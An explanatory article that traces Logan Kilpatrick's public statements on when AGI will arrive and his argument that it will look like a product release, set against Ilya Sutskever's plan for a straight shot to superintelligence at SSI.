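# Logan Kilpatrick's public statements on when AGI will arrive and what it will look like

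## Who Logan Kilpatrick is and what he said about AGI at OpenAI

Logan Kilpatrick is an American software engineer who leads product for Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, which outside programmers use to build on Google's AI models. Before that he ran developer relations at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On X and in podcast interviews, he often talks about how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and what people will notice when it does. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do the mental work people do. People probably follow his statements because he has worked at two of the companies trying to build it.

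Kilpatrick came to AI through open-source scientific computing. AI Engineer's *Logan Kilpatrick*, a conference biography, lists machine learning at Apple, lunar-rover software at NASA and work as community manager for Julia, a programming language popular with scientists. OpenAI then hired him as its first developer advocate, in November 2022 according to the Wikipedia article *Logan Kilpatrick*. But his post announcing his first day, reproduced in Cerebral Valley's *Our chat with OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick (Pt. 1)*, is dated 5 December 2022, and he remembers that first day as the day ChatGPT reached a million users. He left OpenAI in March 2024, and in April Quartz reported his move to Google.

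A developer advocate helps outside programmers use a company's product and passes their complaints to the people who can fix it. In early 2023, in his first public interview in the job, Kilpatrick explained on Latent Space's *ChatGPT, GPT4 hype, and Building LLM-native products* that he mostly worked on documentation, rather than the conference talks and demos the role often involves, because OpenAI already had more attention than it could handle. A year later he was head of developer relations and also ran the developer forum, and he told Cerebral Valley, an AI newsletter, that much of the work resembled communications. When users complained to him that GPT-4 had become lazy, he passed the complaints on because he could not improve the model himself.

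At Google he moved into product management. *Explaining AI Studio* (Rijo, 2026) describes AI Studio as a free web tool for testing Gemini models, getting the keys that let software call them, and building apps. Google gives his current title as product lead for AI Studio and the Gemini API at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. In June 2026, on Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, he spoke of "our team" in Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site. That team runs AI benchmarks and works with DeepMind on an arena where models play games, as a rough gauge of progress towards AGI. This is the closest his work comes to measuring AGI. At both companies his job has been to get programmers to build on the company's models, rather than to forecast AI or research its safety.

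### What the words mean

AGI here means AI that matches people across a broad range of mental tasks, though there is no agreed definition or test. In December 2024, as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, Vahid Kazemi of OpenAI wrote that the company already had AGI, but conceded in the same post that it had not achieved "better than any human at any task". Kazemi was using a lower bar for AGI than other people do.

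Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in all areas. Fortune (2024) used a stricter definition: systems more capable than the collective intelligence of all humans.

A *model* is a trained network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns an input into an output. A *product* is what a user interacts with, a model combined with memory, tools, an interface and links to other software. GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a product. Developers use an *API* to call a company's model from their own software. Kilpatrick's use of "model" varies. He told Sequoia Capital that two years earlier the word had meant just a set of weights, and that it now covers the system around them too. The older meaning fits most of his statements from 2023 and early 2024.

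### 2023: mostly about speed

In his first year at OpenAI, Kilpatrick talked a good deal about the pace of change but little about AGI, and his statements were more enthusiasm than forecast. On 7 January 2023, with ChatGPT about a month old, he posted that the average person "does not yet fully grasp" how much it would affect human life in the next four to five years. That period ends in January 2028, but the claim can't be checked because he named nothing that would have to change by then. On 25 July he posted that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, "are the future". On 10 November he said the same of texting with an AI assistant, having just worked on a demo of it.

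In the Latent Space interview, the hosts asked how coding assistants would evolve, and one of them compared the tools of the time to a junior engineer. Kilpatrick thought the tools would probably progress from junior to principal engineer "pretty quickly". He said that going from doing 60% of the work really well to doing 90% of it was within reach in the next couple of years. This is the most specific forecast from his OpenAI interviews, but it covers only coding.

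At the end, the hosts asked what one thing everyone should take away about AI. Kilpatrick said people had long laughed off the warning that AI would take their jobs, and fairly, because it wasn't happening. He said things would now "accelerate very, very quickly", and those who ignored the tools might get left behind. He mentioned AGI only in passing, without a definition or a date. He was worried about people's livelihoods and recommended that they start using the products.

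### Early 2024: products that pay for AGI

A year later, AGI had become a regular part of his answers. On 24 January 2024, Kilpatrick recorded an episode of *Lenny's Podcast*, a show about building products, which came out in February. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked how OpenAI decided what to build. Kilpatrick said the first test was whether a project would help the company get to AGI. He called higher user engagement a "shiny reward" that had to pass the same test. He also treated revenue as a proxy for progress toward AGI, because it buys the computing power needed to train better models, which bring the goal closer.

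He gave a fuller version within weeks, in Cerebral Valley's *Our chat with OpenAI's Logan Kilpatrick (Pt. 2)*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the path to AGI requires careful, iterative releases so that society can adjust. The interviewer asked whether this was the main reason OpenAI had turned so much research into products. Kilpatrick called it a huge element, but said products also helped fund AGI, which would be expensive to build. OpenAI would spend revenue from ChatGPT and the API on GPUs, the chips that train models, to "ultimately train what will become AGI". He added that products spread the benefits widely, which was part of the company's mission.

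Kilpatrick brought up Altman's remark that OpenAI could sit in a closed lab for five years and then make AGI. He thought that was "maybe true", but that success was far more likely if OpenAI put products out in the world. The five years were Altman's hypothetical, and Kilpatrick gave no date of his own.

That answer doesn't fit well with what he said later. In it, AGI is something a company trains after a series of products, but he later said that AGI will itself be a product. He also argued against the closed lab, but on 30 December 2024 he posted that a direct attempt at superintelligence looked more probable by the month.

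The funding argument is a plausible account of how OpenAI funded itself, but a very weak test for what to build. If revenue leads to AGI, then anything that sells helps with AGI, so the test rules out almost nothing. Kilpatrick came close to admitting this to Rachitsky when he allowed that optimising engagement might turn out to get OpenAI to AGI sooner.

Rachitsky also asked what builders should plan for with GPT-5, which was then unreleased and the subject of what he called wild expectations. Kilpatrick tried to lower those expectations. He said that when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, everyone decided that everything was different, then slowly came to see it as a really effective tool. GPT-5 would solve a new class of problems, he said, but the world would still have the same problems, and the model would "become very normal very quickly". Builders who planned for people getting used to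 it would have an edge. He also said that GPT-4 was the first model whose capabilities OpenAI could reliably predict from the computing power used to train it, and he was curious whether that would hold again. When Rachitsky joked that one of the colleagues on OpenAI's Slack might secretly be an AGI, Kilpatrick said, "There is no AGIs yet."

When Kilpatrick touched on safety in these two interviews, he talked about governance and misuse. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Kilpatrick told Rachitsky he was grateful that this had happened when it did. He said the stakes were already relatively high, since people had built businesses on OpenAI, but a little lower than they would be later. If OpenAI disappeared now, he said, somebody else would build a model and carry on towards general intelligence. He thought the same crisis "five or ten years"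 later could have ended much worse without the changes to the board that he hoped for. This is the closest he came in these interviews to giving a timescale for AGI, but it is only a guess about when the stakes will be higher.

Cerebral Valley asked him about open-source AI, an awkward subject for someone with his background. He said that publishing PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, carries no real risk, but that if a model as capable as GPT-4 is published, people can undo its safety training and will then do bad things with it. He expected this problem to get harder as models improved. OpenAI held the same position, which also protected its business, though that doesn't make the position wrong.

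He was more practical about agents, saying the internet was not ready for "20 billion agents running around loose" and clicking on things unpredictably. Before trusting agents with much, he wanted a better model and new infrastructure, such as a separate way for agents to access websites. He was glad that regulators had begun to take AGI seriously, because he thought the world should be ready when it arrives. He did not discuss the possibility that most safety researchers focus on, that an AGI might pursue goals its makers never intended.

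### Mid-2024: less impact than people think

Raza Habib interviewed Kilpatrick for *What is beyond OpenAI?* in mid-2024, a few months after Kilpatrick joined Google. Habib, who runs Humanloop, a company that sells tools for building with language models, asked what Kilpatrick would tell someone who thought progress was flattening out. Kilpatrick had some sympathy for that view. It didn't feel to him as if the world had taken another big step in the nearly two years since GPT-4 finished training.

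Kilpatrick said that change comes "slowly, then suddenly" and that doubters were overlooking the practical limits that had disappeared. Models could now take in far more text at once, developers could call them far more often, and each call cost much less. These improvements change what people can build with a model, though they don't make the model smarter.

Habib pressed him on whether the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Kilpatrick expected models to keep improving, but thought the leap would come from the systems people built around them. His example was the demo of Devin, a coding agent. It looked like a jump in capability, but he said it came from a well-designed system around the model rather than anything special in the model itself. His later argument for AGI as a product starts from a similar idea.

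Kilpatrick then said that if we had AGI right now, it would matter less than people think, an unusual view for someone in his position. Most of what people want requires physical work, which software can't do. He questioned how AGI would help anyone build more houses. It might speed up the permits for a skyscraper, but he couldn't see it cutting construction from ten years to one. It might also make the management of a highway project 20% more efficient, and he would sit in a little less traffic.

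He made one large exception, for AI research. Because that work is almost entirely digital, he said, an AGI with enough chips could run enormous numbers of experiments in parallel and would probably hit on something new. Habib replied that computing power would soon become the limit. Kilpatrick agreed, and added that he didn't see AGI building data centres much faster either.

This seems about right for the period just after AGI arrives, because physical processes, such as concrete setting, will still take time. But the exception is bigger than he suggested. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that humanoid robots would be enormously valuable because they move atoms. If AGI speeds up AI research even somewhat, better robots are an obvious result, and they would begin to ease the bottleneck he was counting on. He didn't take the argument that far. He also never defined the AGI he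 had in mind, though he evidently meant a system that does software and paperwork and has no body.

### The record, and his stake in it

Kilpatrick's interviews are better documented than his posts. The interviews have transcripts, so readers can check both the questions and the answers, but some of the transcription is rough. The *Lenny's Podcast* transcript, for example, at one point renders OpenAI as "Vulcan AI". Many of the posts survive mainly as quotations in the press. The 2023 posts above have firm dates because Cerebral Valley embedded them in its interviews. The source for the post about AGI's limited impact is Kilpatrick's own paraphrase to Habib, in which he dated the post to "a few weeks or months ago". When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital remarked in 2026 that X keeps a public record of all his predictions, he joked that he needed to turn on automatic deletion.

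Huang also asked whether Kilpatrick's posts had caused concern at Google and whether he had needed approval from the communications staff. "I don't have to get my tweets approved all the time," Kilpatrick said. He praised those colleagues and said he was always trying not to lose their trust and goodwill. He said his purpose was to tell Google's story to developers in a way that feels authentic, which is hard for a company of that size. During his OpenAI years, his biography on Scaling DevTools, a podcast about developer tools, read "Ambassador for AGI, my views!"

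Kilpatrick benefits when developers build on his employer's models, and he told Habib that he also invests a lot in startups, often ones that make tools for developers. This gives him reason both to excite developers and to reassure them, because they build when they believe that models are improving fast and that the next model will leave room for their product. Telling them that GPT-5 would do everything would have been bad for business. His remarks that lower expectations therefore suit his job about as well as his excited ones do, and their modesty doesn't make them more credible.

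Kilpatrick is close to the work, but it is easy to overrate how close. He told Habib that he tried GPT-4 in internal demos before its release but didn't grasp how good it was until he saw what developers made with it. He also told Habib to take his view of Google's research groups with a grain of salt, since he wasn't part of them. He sees better than almost anyone outside these companies what large numbers of programmers try to do with a model and where it falls short. That makes him worth listening to on when a capability becomes practical enough to build a business on, but it is weak evidence about when a laboratory will reach AGI. He did not name a year in any of these interviews.

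## The December 2024 posts: a direct path to superintelligence, and AGI as a product release

On 30 December 2024, about nine months after he left OpenAI, Kilpatrick posted a short thread on X with two claims about AI's future. Windows Central's *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"* quoted much of it. He opened by writing that a "straight shot" to artificial superintelligence (ASI) looked "more and more probable by the month", and added "this is what Ilya saw".

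Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke afterwards, on the theory that something in the lab had alarmed him. In June 2024, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024).

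SSI planned a straight shot to ASI, without releasing models or products on the way. Its statement of purpose, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promises "one goal and one product" and a business model that keeps commercial pressure away from the research. Sutskever said there would be no products before superintelligence, which GZERO Media's *What is "safe" superintelligence?* took to mean no competitor to ChatGPT. He also said he was using "safe" as nuclear engineers do, not to mean content moderation.

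Kilpatrick wrote that he had thought this plan unlikely to work. He believed that a company with a "flywheel" of models and products could "build a real moat", a lasting advantage over its rivals. Customers bring in money and show the company where its model fails, the company uses both to improve the model, and the better model brings in more customers. He had argued much the same to Cerebral Valley early that year. The success of scaling test-time compute changed his mind.

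Kilpatrick gave no probability for a straight shot to superintelligence, so his words could describe a rise from 2% to 5% or from 30% to 60%.

### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computing. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a ten-token answer therefore uses about a thousand times as much computing as one that answers immediately.

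Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. If it doesn't check its steps, it reaches the right answer only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Now suppose the same model, without being retrained or made bigger, uses more computing to check each step and corrects half of its mistakes. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and the final answer is right about 60% of the time. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, the final answer is right about 90% of the time.

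A cruder method is to run the whole problem several times. If each run has a 35% chance of getting the right answer, five independent runs will include at least one right answer about 88% of the time. This only helps if there is a way to pick out the right answer, such as a test that a finished program has to pass.

OpenAI's o1, which came out as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December, was the first widely available model built around this idea. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for right answers, and it learned to write out long chains of reasoning and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 93% when OpenAI used a scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts.

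OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December, ten days before Kilpatrick's thread. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule behind coloured grids. People find most of them easy, but GPT-4o had scored 5%. o3 scored about 76% within the foundation's cost limit. Extra computing still improved the results, but it took roughly 172 times as much to raise the score to about 88%.

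### Why this might help a lab with no products

Kilpatrick didn't argue this step in any detail, but a plausible version of the argument is that the flywheel matters most when a model improves by learning from its users. Reasoning models improve by practising on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, so a laboratory can improve them without users. If the gains come from a new training idea, a small laboratory with the right idea could catch up.

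Sutskever has made parts of this case himself. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that o1's reasoning was arguably "not the most compute-heavy thing in the world". He also pointed out that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 GPUs of that era for any experiment. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than its rivals, but he said the gap in research computing was a lot smaller because the rivals used a lot of their computing to serve customers and a lot of their staff's time on product features.

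Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever answered that rivals spread their computing over many more projects. That may be true, but SSI would still need a better idea than its rivals have to make up a difference that large, and nobody outside SSI and its investors can check whether it has one.

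Kilpatrick's inference has a simpler problem. The results that changed his mind came from OpenAI, which had the most popular AI product in the world at the time. They were good evidence that AI would keep improving quickly, but much weaker evidence that a company could do without products, because the flywheel had just produced them. Long chains of reasoning also make every answer more expensive, which favours whoever has the most chips, and selling products is a good way to pay for chips.

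Sutskever doesn't seem to be counting on test-time compute either. He told Patel that what AI companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a lot depended on understanding how a system can generalise reliably from a few examples, as people do. He said SSI had a different technical approach. He may have thought otherwise in 2024, but these remarks make "this is what Ilya saw" look like a guess.

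### AGI as a product release

Kilpatrick then turned to AGI. "We are still going to get AGI," he wrote, but four years earlier the consensus had been that it would be an inflection point in history. Now he thought it would "just look a lot like a product release", with many iterations and similar options on the market within a short time. He added that this was "likely the best outcome for humanity" and that he was happy about it. (There wasn't really a consensus in 2020. Researchers were already arguing about whether AI would advance abruptly or gradually.)

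He didn't say why this would be the best outcome, but "similar options in the market" suggests one reason, that nobody would own AGI alone. If several companies sell comparable systems within months of each other, customers can switch between them and no company can dictate terms. Sutskever also expects something like this. He told Patel that when one AI company makes an advance, others scramble to produce something similar and prices fall, and that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time.

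"Many iterations" suggests another reason, that people would have time to adapt. Patel made this argument to Sutskever more fully than Kilpatrick has. Patel couldn't think of another kind of engineering in which people had made something safe mostly by thinking about how to do it. Aeroplanes and Linux became more reliable because people used them, found the failures and fixed them.

These are good reasons to prefer a series of releases to one laboratory suddenly unveiling AGI. But learning from failure works only while the failures are small enough to recover from. After a plane crash, engineers are still alive to study the wreckage, but people who worry about very capable AI mostly worry about failures too large to recover from.

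Competition also pushes companies to take risks. Sutskever called the market a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. A company whose closest rival is a month behind could lose its lead by spending an extra month on safety testing. The close competition that stops any one company from owning AGI therefore also discourages caution, and the least careful company can cause trouble for everybody.

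Another difficulty is that the public can only adapt to what companies release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic widely released Fable 5, which the Associated Press (2026) described as a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic had tightly restricted access to Mythos 5 because of cybersecurity fears. That was probably a sensible precaution, and it shows that even a careful company can widen the gap between what it has and what the public sees.

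This gap matters more given what Kilpatrick had told Habib, that AI research was the one field where AGI would have a very large effect straight away. A company with AGI could therefore use it privately for research for months before selling it, and might be far ahead even while the products on the market all looked alike.

He makes a reasonable case that many releases are better than one sudden one, but calling them the "best outcome for humanity" is a much bigger claim. A slower series of releases, with safety tests that every company had to pass, would presumably be even better, and he didn't consider it.

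### What Altman said and Kilpatrick didn't

Windows Central presented the post as building on remarks by Altman. By its account, Altman had said that AGI would come within five years on current hardware and would pass quickly with little effect on society. He had also said that the safety concerns people had raised would not arise when AGI arrived.

Kilpatrick's post was about how AGI would arrive, while Altman was talking about its effects. A product release can change a great deal, as the iPhone and ChatGPT did, and nothing in Kilpatrick's post implies that AGI would have little effect or be safe. He had come closer to Altman's position in mid-2024, when he played down AGI's impact to Habib, but that was a separate argument that he didn't repeat in the thread.

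### Whether the two claims fit together

Kilpatrick wrote that we are "still going to get AGI", so it is wrong to summarize the thread as a prediction that AI will bypass AGI and go directly to superintelligence (ASI). A straight shot to ASI skips the releases along the way. A laboratory taking that path would presumably build something as capable as a person at some point but not sell it.

On this reading, the claims are compatible because they can be about different companies. SSI could work in private while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic release one model after another, and AGI would reach the public as a product from one of those three.

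The two posts are much harder to reconcile once Kilpatrick calls the product release the best outcome for humanity. If gradual releases are good because nobody owns AGI alone and everybody has time to adapt, then a straight shot is bad because one company would have ASI and the public would have had no practice with anything that company built. A rival's straight shot could also make the AGI products obsolete soon after they came out. By his own reasoning, the first post described a bad outcome that was becoming more likely by the month, but he showed no sign of worry.

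The two claims could both hold if the straight shot took long enough for the world to get used to AGI from other companies first. That might well happen, but Kilpatrick would have to argue for it.

### The straight shot since 2024

Sutskever has become less sure of the plan than Kilpatrick's post might suggest. When Patel asked in November 2025 whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence, he said "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but he said SSI might change course because building superintelligence might take a long time and because there was real value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

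He said he had changed his mind on this over the past year and now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that even people who work on AI struggle to imagine systems much more powerful than today's, and that reading an essay about such a system can't compare with seeing one do things.

Sutskever also said that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first. Marketing AI Institute fairly called this a hedge on SSI's original promise. The superintelligence he described would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, so some of its learning would have to happen after release. He thought it would take 5 to 20 years to build a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman. Sutskever had been moving towards the case for releases that Kilpatrick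 made at OpenAI, while Kilpatrick had been warming to Sutskever's plan.

SSI has meanwhile attracted a lot of money. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that its new backers included Alphabet, Google's parent company, so Kilpatrick's employer now has a stake in the straight shot to superintelligence as well as in its own AI products. Later that year Meta offered to buy SSI. Sutskever refused, and Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta.

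In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made a further investment in SSI, worth multiple billions of dollars according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cited Bloomberg. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. Nvidia said it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, which Sutskever called "worthy of scaling up". This is some evidence that SSI's research is promising, since Nvidia saw it before investing. But Nvidia also makes the chips SSI will use, so it had more than one reason to invest.

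In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a product might be close, but none appeared. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026), a forecast dated 14 November, found that SSI had released no model, product, API or paper in the 29 months since its founding, and gave a 5% chance of any public release or demonstration before the end of the year.

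That silence is part of SSI's plan, so it doesn't count against the company. But two years after Kilpatrick's thread, there is still no public result to support the straight shot. His original objection has held up better. FutureSearch estimated that SSI had raised roughly $8 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell products, had valuations in the trillions.

### "Ilya was right"

On 12 June 2026 Kilpatrick posted "Ilya was right". He didn't say what Sutskever had been right about, and people who replied connected the post with that day's news, so it may not have been a second endorsement of the straight shot.

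The news was that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, on national security grounds. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records that the order took effect on 12 June and ended on 30 June.

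If the post was about the order, Kilpatrick may have been thinking of Sutskever's prediction to Patel that governments and the public would want to do something about AI as it became more visibly powerful. The order fits that prediction well. Kilpatrick may instead have meant that a company with no customers has no service for a government to shut down. That would be a political argument for the straight shot, unrelated to test-time compute. It would also be shaky, because SSI has an office in Tel Aviv, and a similar order covering its models would presumably lock out some of its own researchers.

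## The argument that AGI will be a product and not a model

In the December 2024 thread that Windows Central quoted, Kilpatrick wrote that AGI would look like a product release, but he said little about why. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Nathan Labenz in Cognitive Revolution's *The Decade of May 15-22, 2025*. They recorded the interview in early June 2025, soon after I/O, Google's annual developer conference.

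Labenz asked what AI still lacked for AGI and mentioned memory as a common answer. Kilpatrick agreed about memory but said AGI would be "much more of a product experience". He expected somebody to release a very good model and people to disagree about whether it was AGI, because everyone now has a different definition. Then somebody would "weave together the right components" around a smart model, and a lot of people would call the result AGI. The model by itself couldn't do everything the product did.

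On this view, AGI might not need a much better model than those of mid-2025. Kilpatrick suggested that long context (a model's ability to use a very large amount of text at once) and reasoning might each have to be 50% better, and that somebody would have to make memory work. He "almost" believed that people could already build a lot of this.

The percentages are only an illustration, and he didn't say what they measure. A model that gets 80% on a reasoning test can't score 50% higher, though it could make half as many mistakes and get 90%. For long context, he had described a measure earlier in the interview, a test in which a model has to find eight items in a long text. He was delighted that the newest Gemini 2.5 Pro did about 20% better than its rivals on it, which suggests that a 50% improvement would be a lot to ask for.

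He called all this a guess and a hypothesis, and said "we'll see if this plays out". But by the end of the same answer, he said that a product experience would "definitely" be what gets us to AGI in the short term. It seems fairer to treat his claim as a guess.

### Why he treats memory separately

Kilpatrick described memory as an "engineering, neuroscience, human psychology problem" of bringing up the right things at the right time. Storing information is the easy part. Suppose you ask an assistant that has ten years of your messages to book a restaurant for your sister's birthday. It would help if the assistant remembered her shellfish allergy, which she mentioned once in 2019. But your request doesn't mention shellfish, so a search for similar words will miss that message and return dozens about other restaurants.

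Enlarging the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, doesn't solve this. In Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding* (May 2026), Labenz asked Kilpatrick and Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models, why windows had stopped growing at about a million tokens. Kilpatrick said a request of that size can cost a few dollars, and few customers want to pay for it. Doshi said much of the extra material distracts the model, and the bigger opportunity is choosing what to include.

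Doshi's answer supports Kilpatrick's view that memory is mostly a problem of selection. But a product doesn't have to do the selecting, because a model could learn to do it. In the 2025 interview, Kilpatrick said that training memory into the model was "very far out there", but that is a forecast about research, and he works on products. Labenz then brought up Titans, a Google research design with a separate memory module, and said that follow-up work had performed well with up to 10 million tokens.

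### More than a chat window

Kilpatrick returned to the idea in April 2026 on the AI Native Dev podcast, in *Logan Kilpatrick on Who Ships AGI* (2026) from Tessl, a company that sells tools for programmers who use coding agents. He said he would be "very surprised" if people ended up typing questions into a plain chat window and calling it AGI because it could do anything. He expected something "very orchestrated", with many parts and "a ton of UI complexity".

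He is probably right about the orchestration. An AI that can do most office work will need to connect to a lot of other software. But users don't have to see those connections, and some of his other remarks suggest they won't.

In the same interview he described prompt engineering, the craft of wording requests and gathering background material for a model, as a bug that people had to work around only because models couldn't find the material themselves. Deep Research tools, by contrast, take a loosely worded question and visit hundreds or thousands of websites to answer it. Programmers now write "skills", which are saved instructions for particular jobs, but he expected models to eventually write or find most of them. If he is right, people will need less interface as AI improves. He also told Sequoia Capital that he would be "way happier" talking to AI in an ordinary texting app than in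 a separate one.

He also expected complexity because general-purpose products take more effort to use. He told Sequoia Capital that when he opens his calendar app, it just shows him his calendar. He therefore expected the industry to produce many specialised products, although somebody might find a "truly magic experience" that does everything. This is awkward for his argument that AGI will be a product, because AGI is general by definition, and if people mostly use specialised products, it is hard to see which one they would call AGI.

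### What a harness adds to a model

Coding agents are the best example of what Kilpatrick means. Suppose a programmer asks a model why an online shop charges some customers twice. Without a harness, the model has only the text of the request. It can list likely causes and write a plausible fix, but it can't read the shop's code or test the fix. The programmer has to paste in the files, run the new code and report any errors.

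A harness does this work instead. It sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as searching the code, opening a file, editing it and running tests. The model replies with a request to use one of them, such as a search for the word "charge". The harness runs the search and sends back the results, and the model then requests another tool. This continues until the tests pass or the harness stops it. When the record of the work gets too long for the context window, the harness can shorten it. It can also block dangerous commands or prompt the programmer for permission.

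The model's weights stay the same, but it achieves more because it gets information it didn't have before and feedback on its errors while it can still fix them.

Tessl argues that models could write code before harnesses made them useful, and that the product layer turned that ability into productivity. Kilpatrick had said much the same about Devin in 2024. But programmers could also run models in a loop before the models were good enough for it. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Harrison Chase of LangChain, which makes harness software, says that running a model in a loop was once mostly a demo, and he credits both better models and better harnesses for the change. Since his company has an interest in crediting harnesses, the models probably deserve at least as much credit as he gives them.

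Coding agents therefore show that a good model needs a lot of product work before people can get the most out of it, but not that product work could turn a 2025 model into AGI. A harness helps most when the model can already do nearly every step. If the model can't diagnose the bug, it will run the tests, fail them and try another fix that doesn't work.

Kilpatrick gave Sequoia Capital a better argument for products. He said it is really hard to make a model good at long programming tasks without a product in which people do those tasks. He said Google had realised this and so made a deal to hire people from Windsurf, a coding start-up, who then built Google's coding product, Antigravity. Google's own engineers use it heavily. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google's internal developer tools went from half a trillion tokens a day in March to more than three trillion in May, and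 that this use had helped to improve Gemini 3.5. Pichai runs Google and was promoting the product, but it makes sense that such use would help to improve a model.

But this claim, that the product is a way to train a better model, differs from the one Kilpatrick made in 2025. It is closer to his argument at OpenAI that products paid for the model that would become AGI.

### How he expects AI to reach people

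Kilpatrick expects AI to reach people through products they already use and through software that other companies build on an API. Pichai counted 13 Google products with more than a billion users each. A team with that many users changes models slowly because it has to test everything and doesn't want the product to behave differently overnight, whereas a small company can switch in a day. Kilpatrick told Labenz in 2025 that outside developers can therefore often adopt Google's new models faster than its own teams. They can also work on narrow problems that a product for everyone has to leave out.

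This helps explain why he said "someone" would build the AGI product, and not that Google would. If the model is only one part, any company with an API key might build the rest. That idea appeals to developers, and Kilpatrick is in charge of the API they would use.

Google runs far more AI than it did in 2024. Labenz gave the 2025 figure as 500 trillion tokens a month, and Kilpatrick called it a 50-fold increase in a year. Both numbers were slightly rounded. Pichai put the monthly total at 9.7 trillion in 2024, roughly 480 trillion in 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. By then the APIs were handling about 19 billion tokens a minute, or roughly 820 trillion a month. If the total includes that traffic, about a quarter of Google's tokens went through the APIs and most of the rest through its own products. In October, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026)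 put API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier.

Tokens are a rough measure of how much people use AI, because reasoning models use a lot of them for each answer and Google writes AI summaries for many searches whether or not the user wants one. User and request counts for the Gemini app are a better measure, and they suggest that people were using AI much more, at least in the app. According to Pichai, its monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million between I/O 2025 and I/O 2026, and its daily requests rose more than sevenfold.

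In 2026 Google also began using Antigravity's harness for Spark, an agent in the Gemini app that works around the clock, and for agent features in Search, Google Cloud and AI Studio. Kilpatrick told Sequoia Capital that each product probably shares about 80% of the harness and adapts the rest. On Cognitive Revolution in 2026, he said that companies now have to rewrite their AI systems every 12 to 18 months, and that with a shared harness each team doesn't have to do it alone. He rated the results so far as "crawl" for most of Google's products, on a scale of crawl, walk and run.

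In the same Sequoia Capital interview, Kilpatrick said that people had built 350,000 Android apps in AI Studio in about a week, many of them for personal use. He thought that probably nobody would have built them otherwise. His own was a gardening app, which he made while planting trees in his backyard. People may have kept using far fewer apps than they built, and he didn't know anyone who had made a successful one this way. But the figure does show how easy it has become to try an idea. If AGI depends on somebody finding the right combination of parts, many more people can now look for it.

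All of this assumes that companies will keep releasing their best models. In 2025 Labenz asked Kilpatrick about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and others, in which AI companies keep their best models for their own research and release weaker ones to the public. Kilpatrick found this hard to believe. He said a company can't really tell how good a model is until it releases it, and developers prefer to build on whichever company seems to have momentum. These are real pressures, but Anthropic still restricted Mythos 5 a year later.

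### Whether this is only about what people notice

Kilpatrick's 2025 argument is mainly a prediction about how people would "feel and experience" AGI and what they would say about it, which is a separate question from what an AI system can do. A system that could do any office job would be AGI by most definitions, even if a company used it only inside its own data centres and no customer had ever seen it.

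The argument has some historical support as a claim about how people will recognize AGI. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 through an API in mid-2022, when Kilpatrick first interviewed there, but he told Habib that essentially only copywriting companies were using it. Then ChatGPT got a million users within days. It ran on a newer model, so the product wasn't the only reason for its success, but the product obviously changed how many people noticed the technology. ChatGPT was also a plain chat window, so it is a bad precedent for his April 2026 prediction.

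Kilpatrick's point about definitions does little to support his argument. If people's different definitions of AGI prevent any model from settling whether it exists, they prevent any product from settling it too. Someone who thinks AGI must make original scientific discoveries won't change their mind because an assistant remembers a shellfish allergy. Kilpatrick claimed only that the product would be the AGI moment "for a lot of folks", but a good enough model could also persuade a lot of people.

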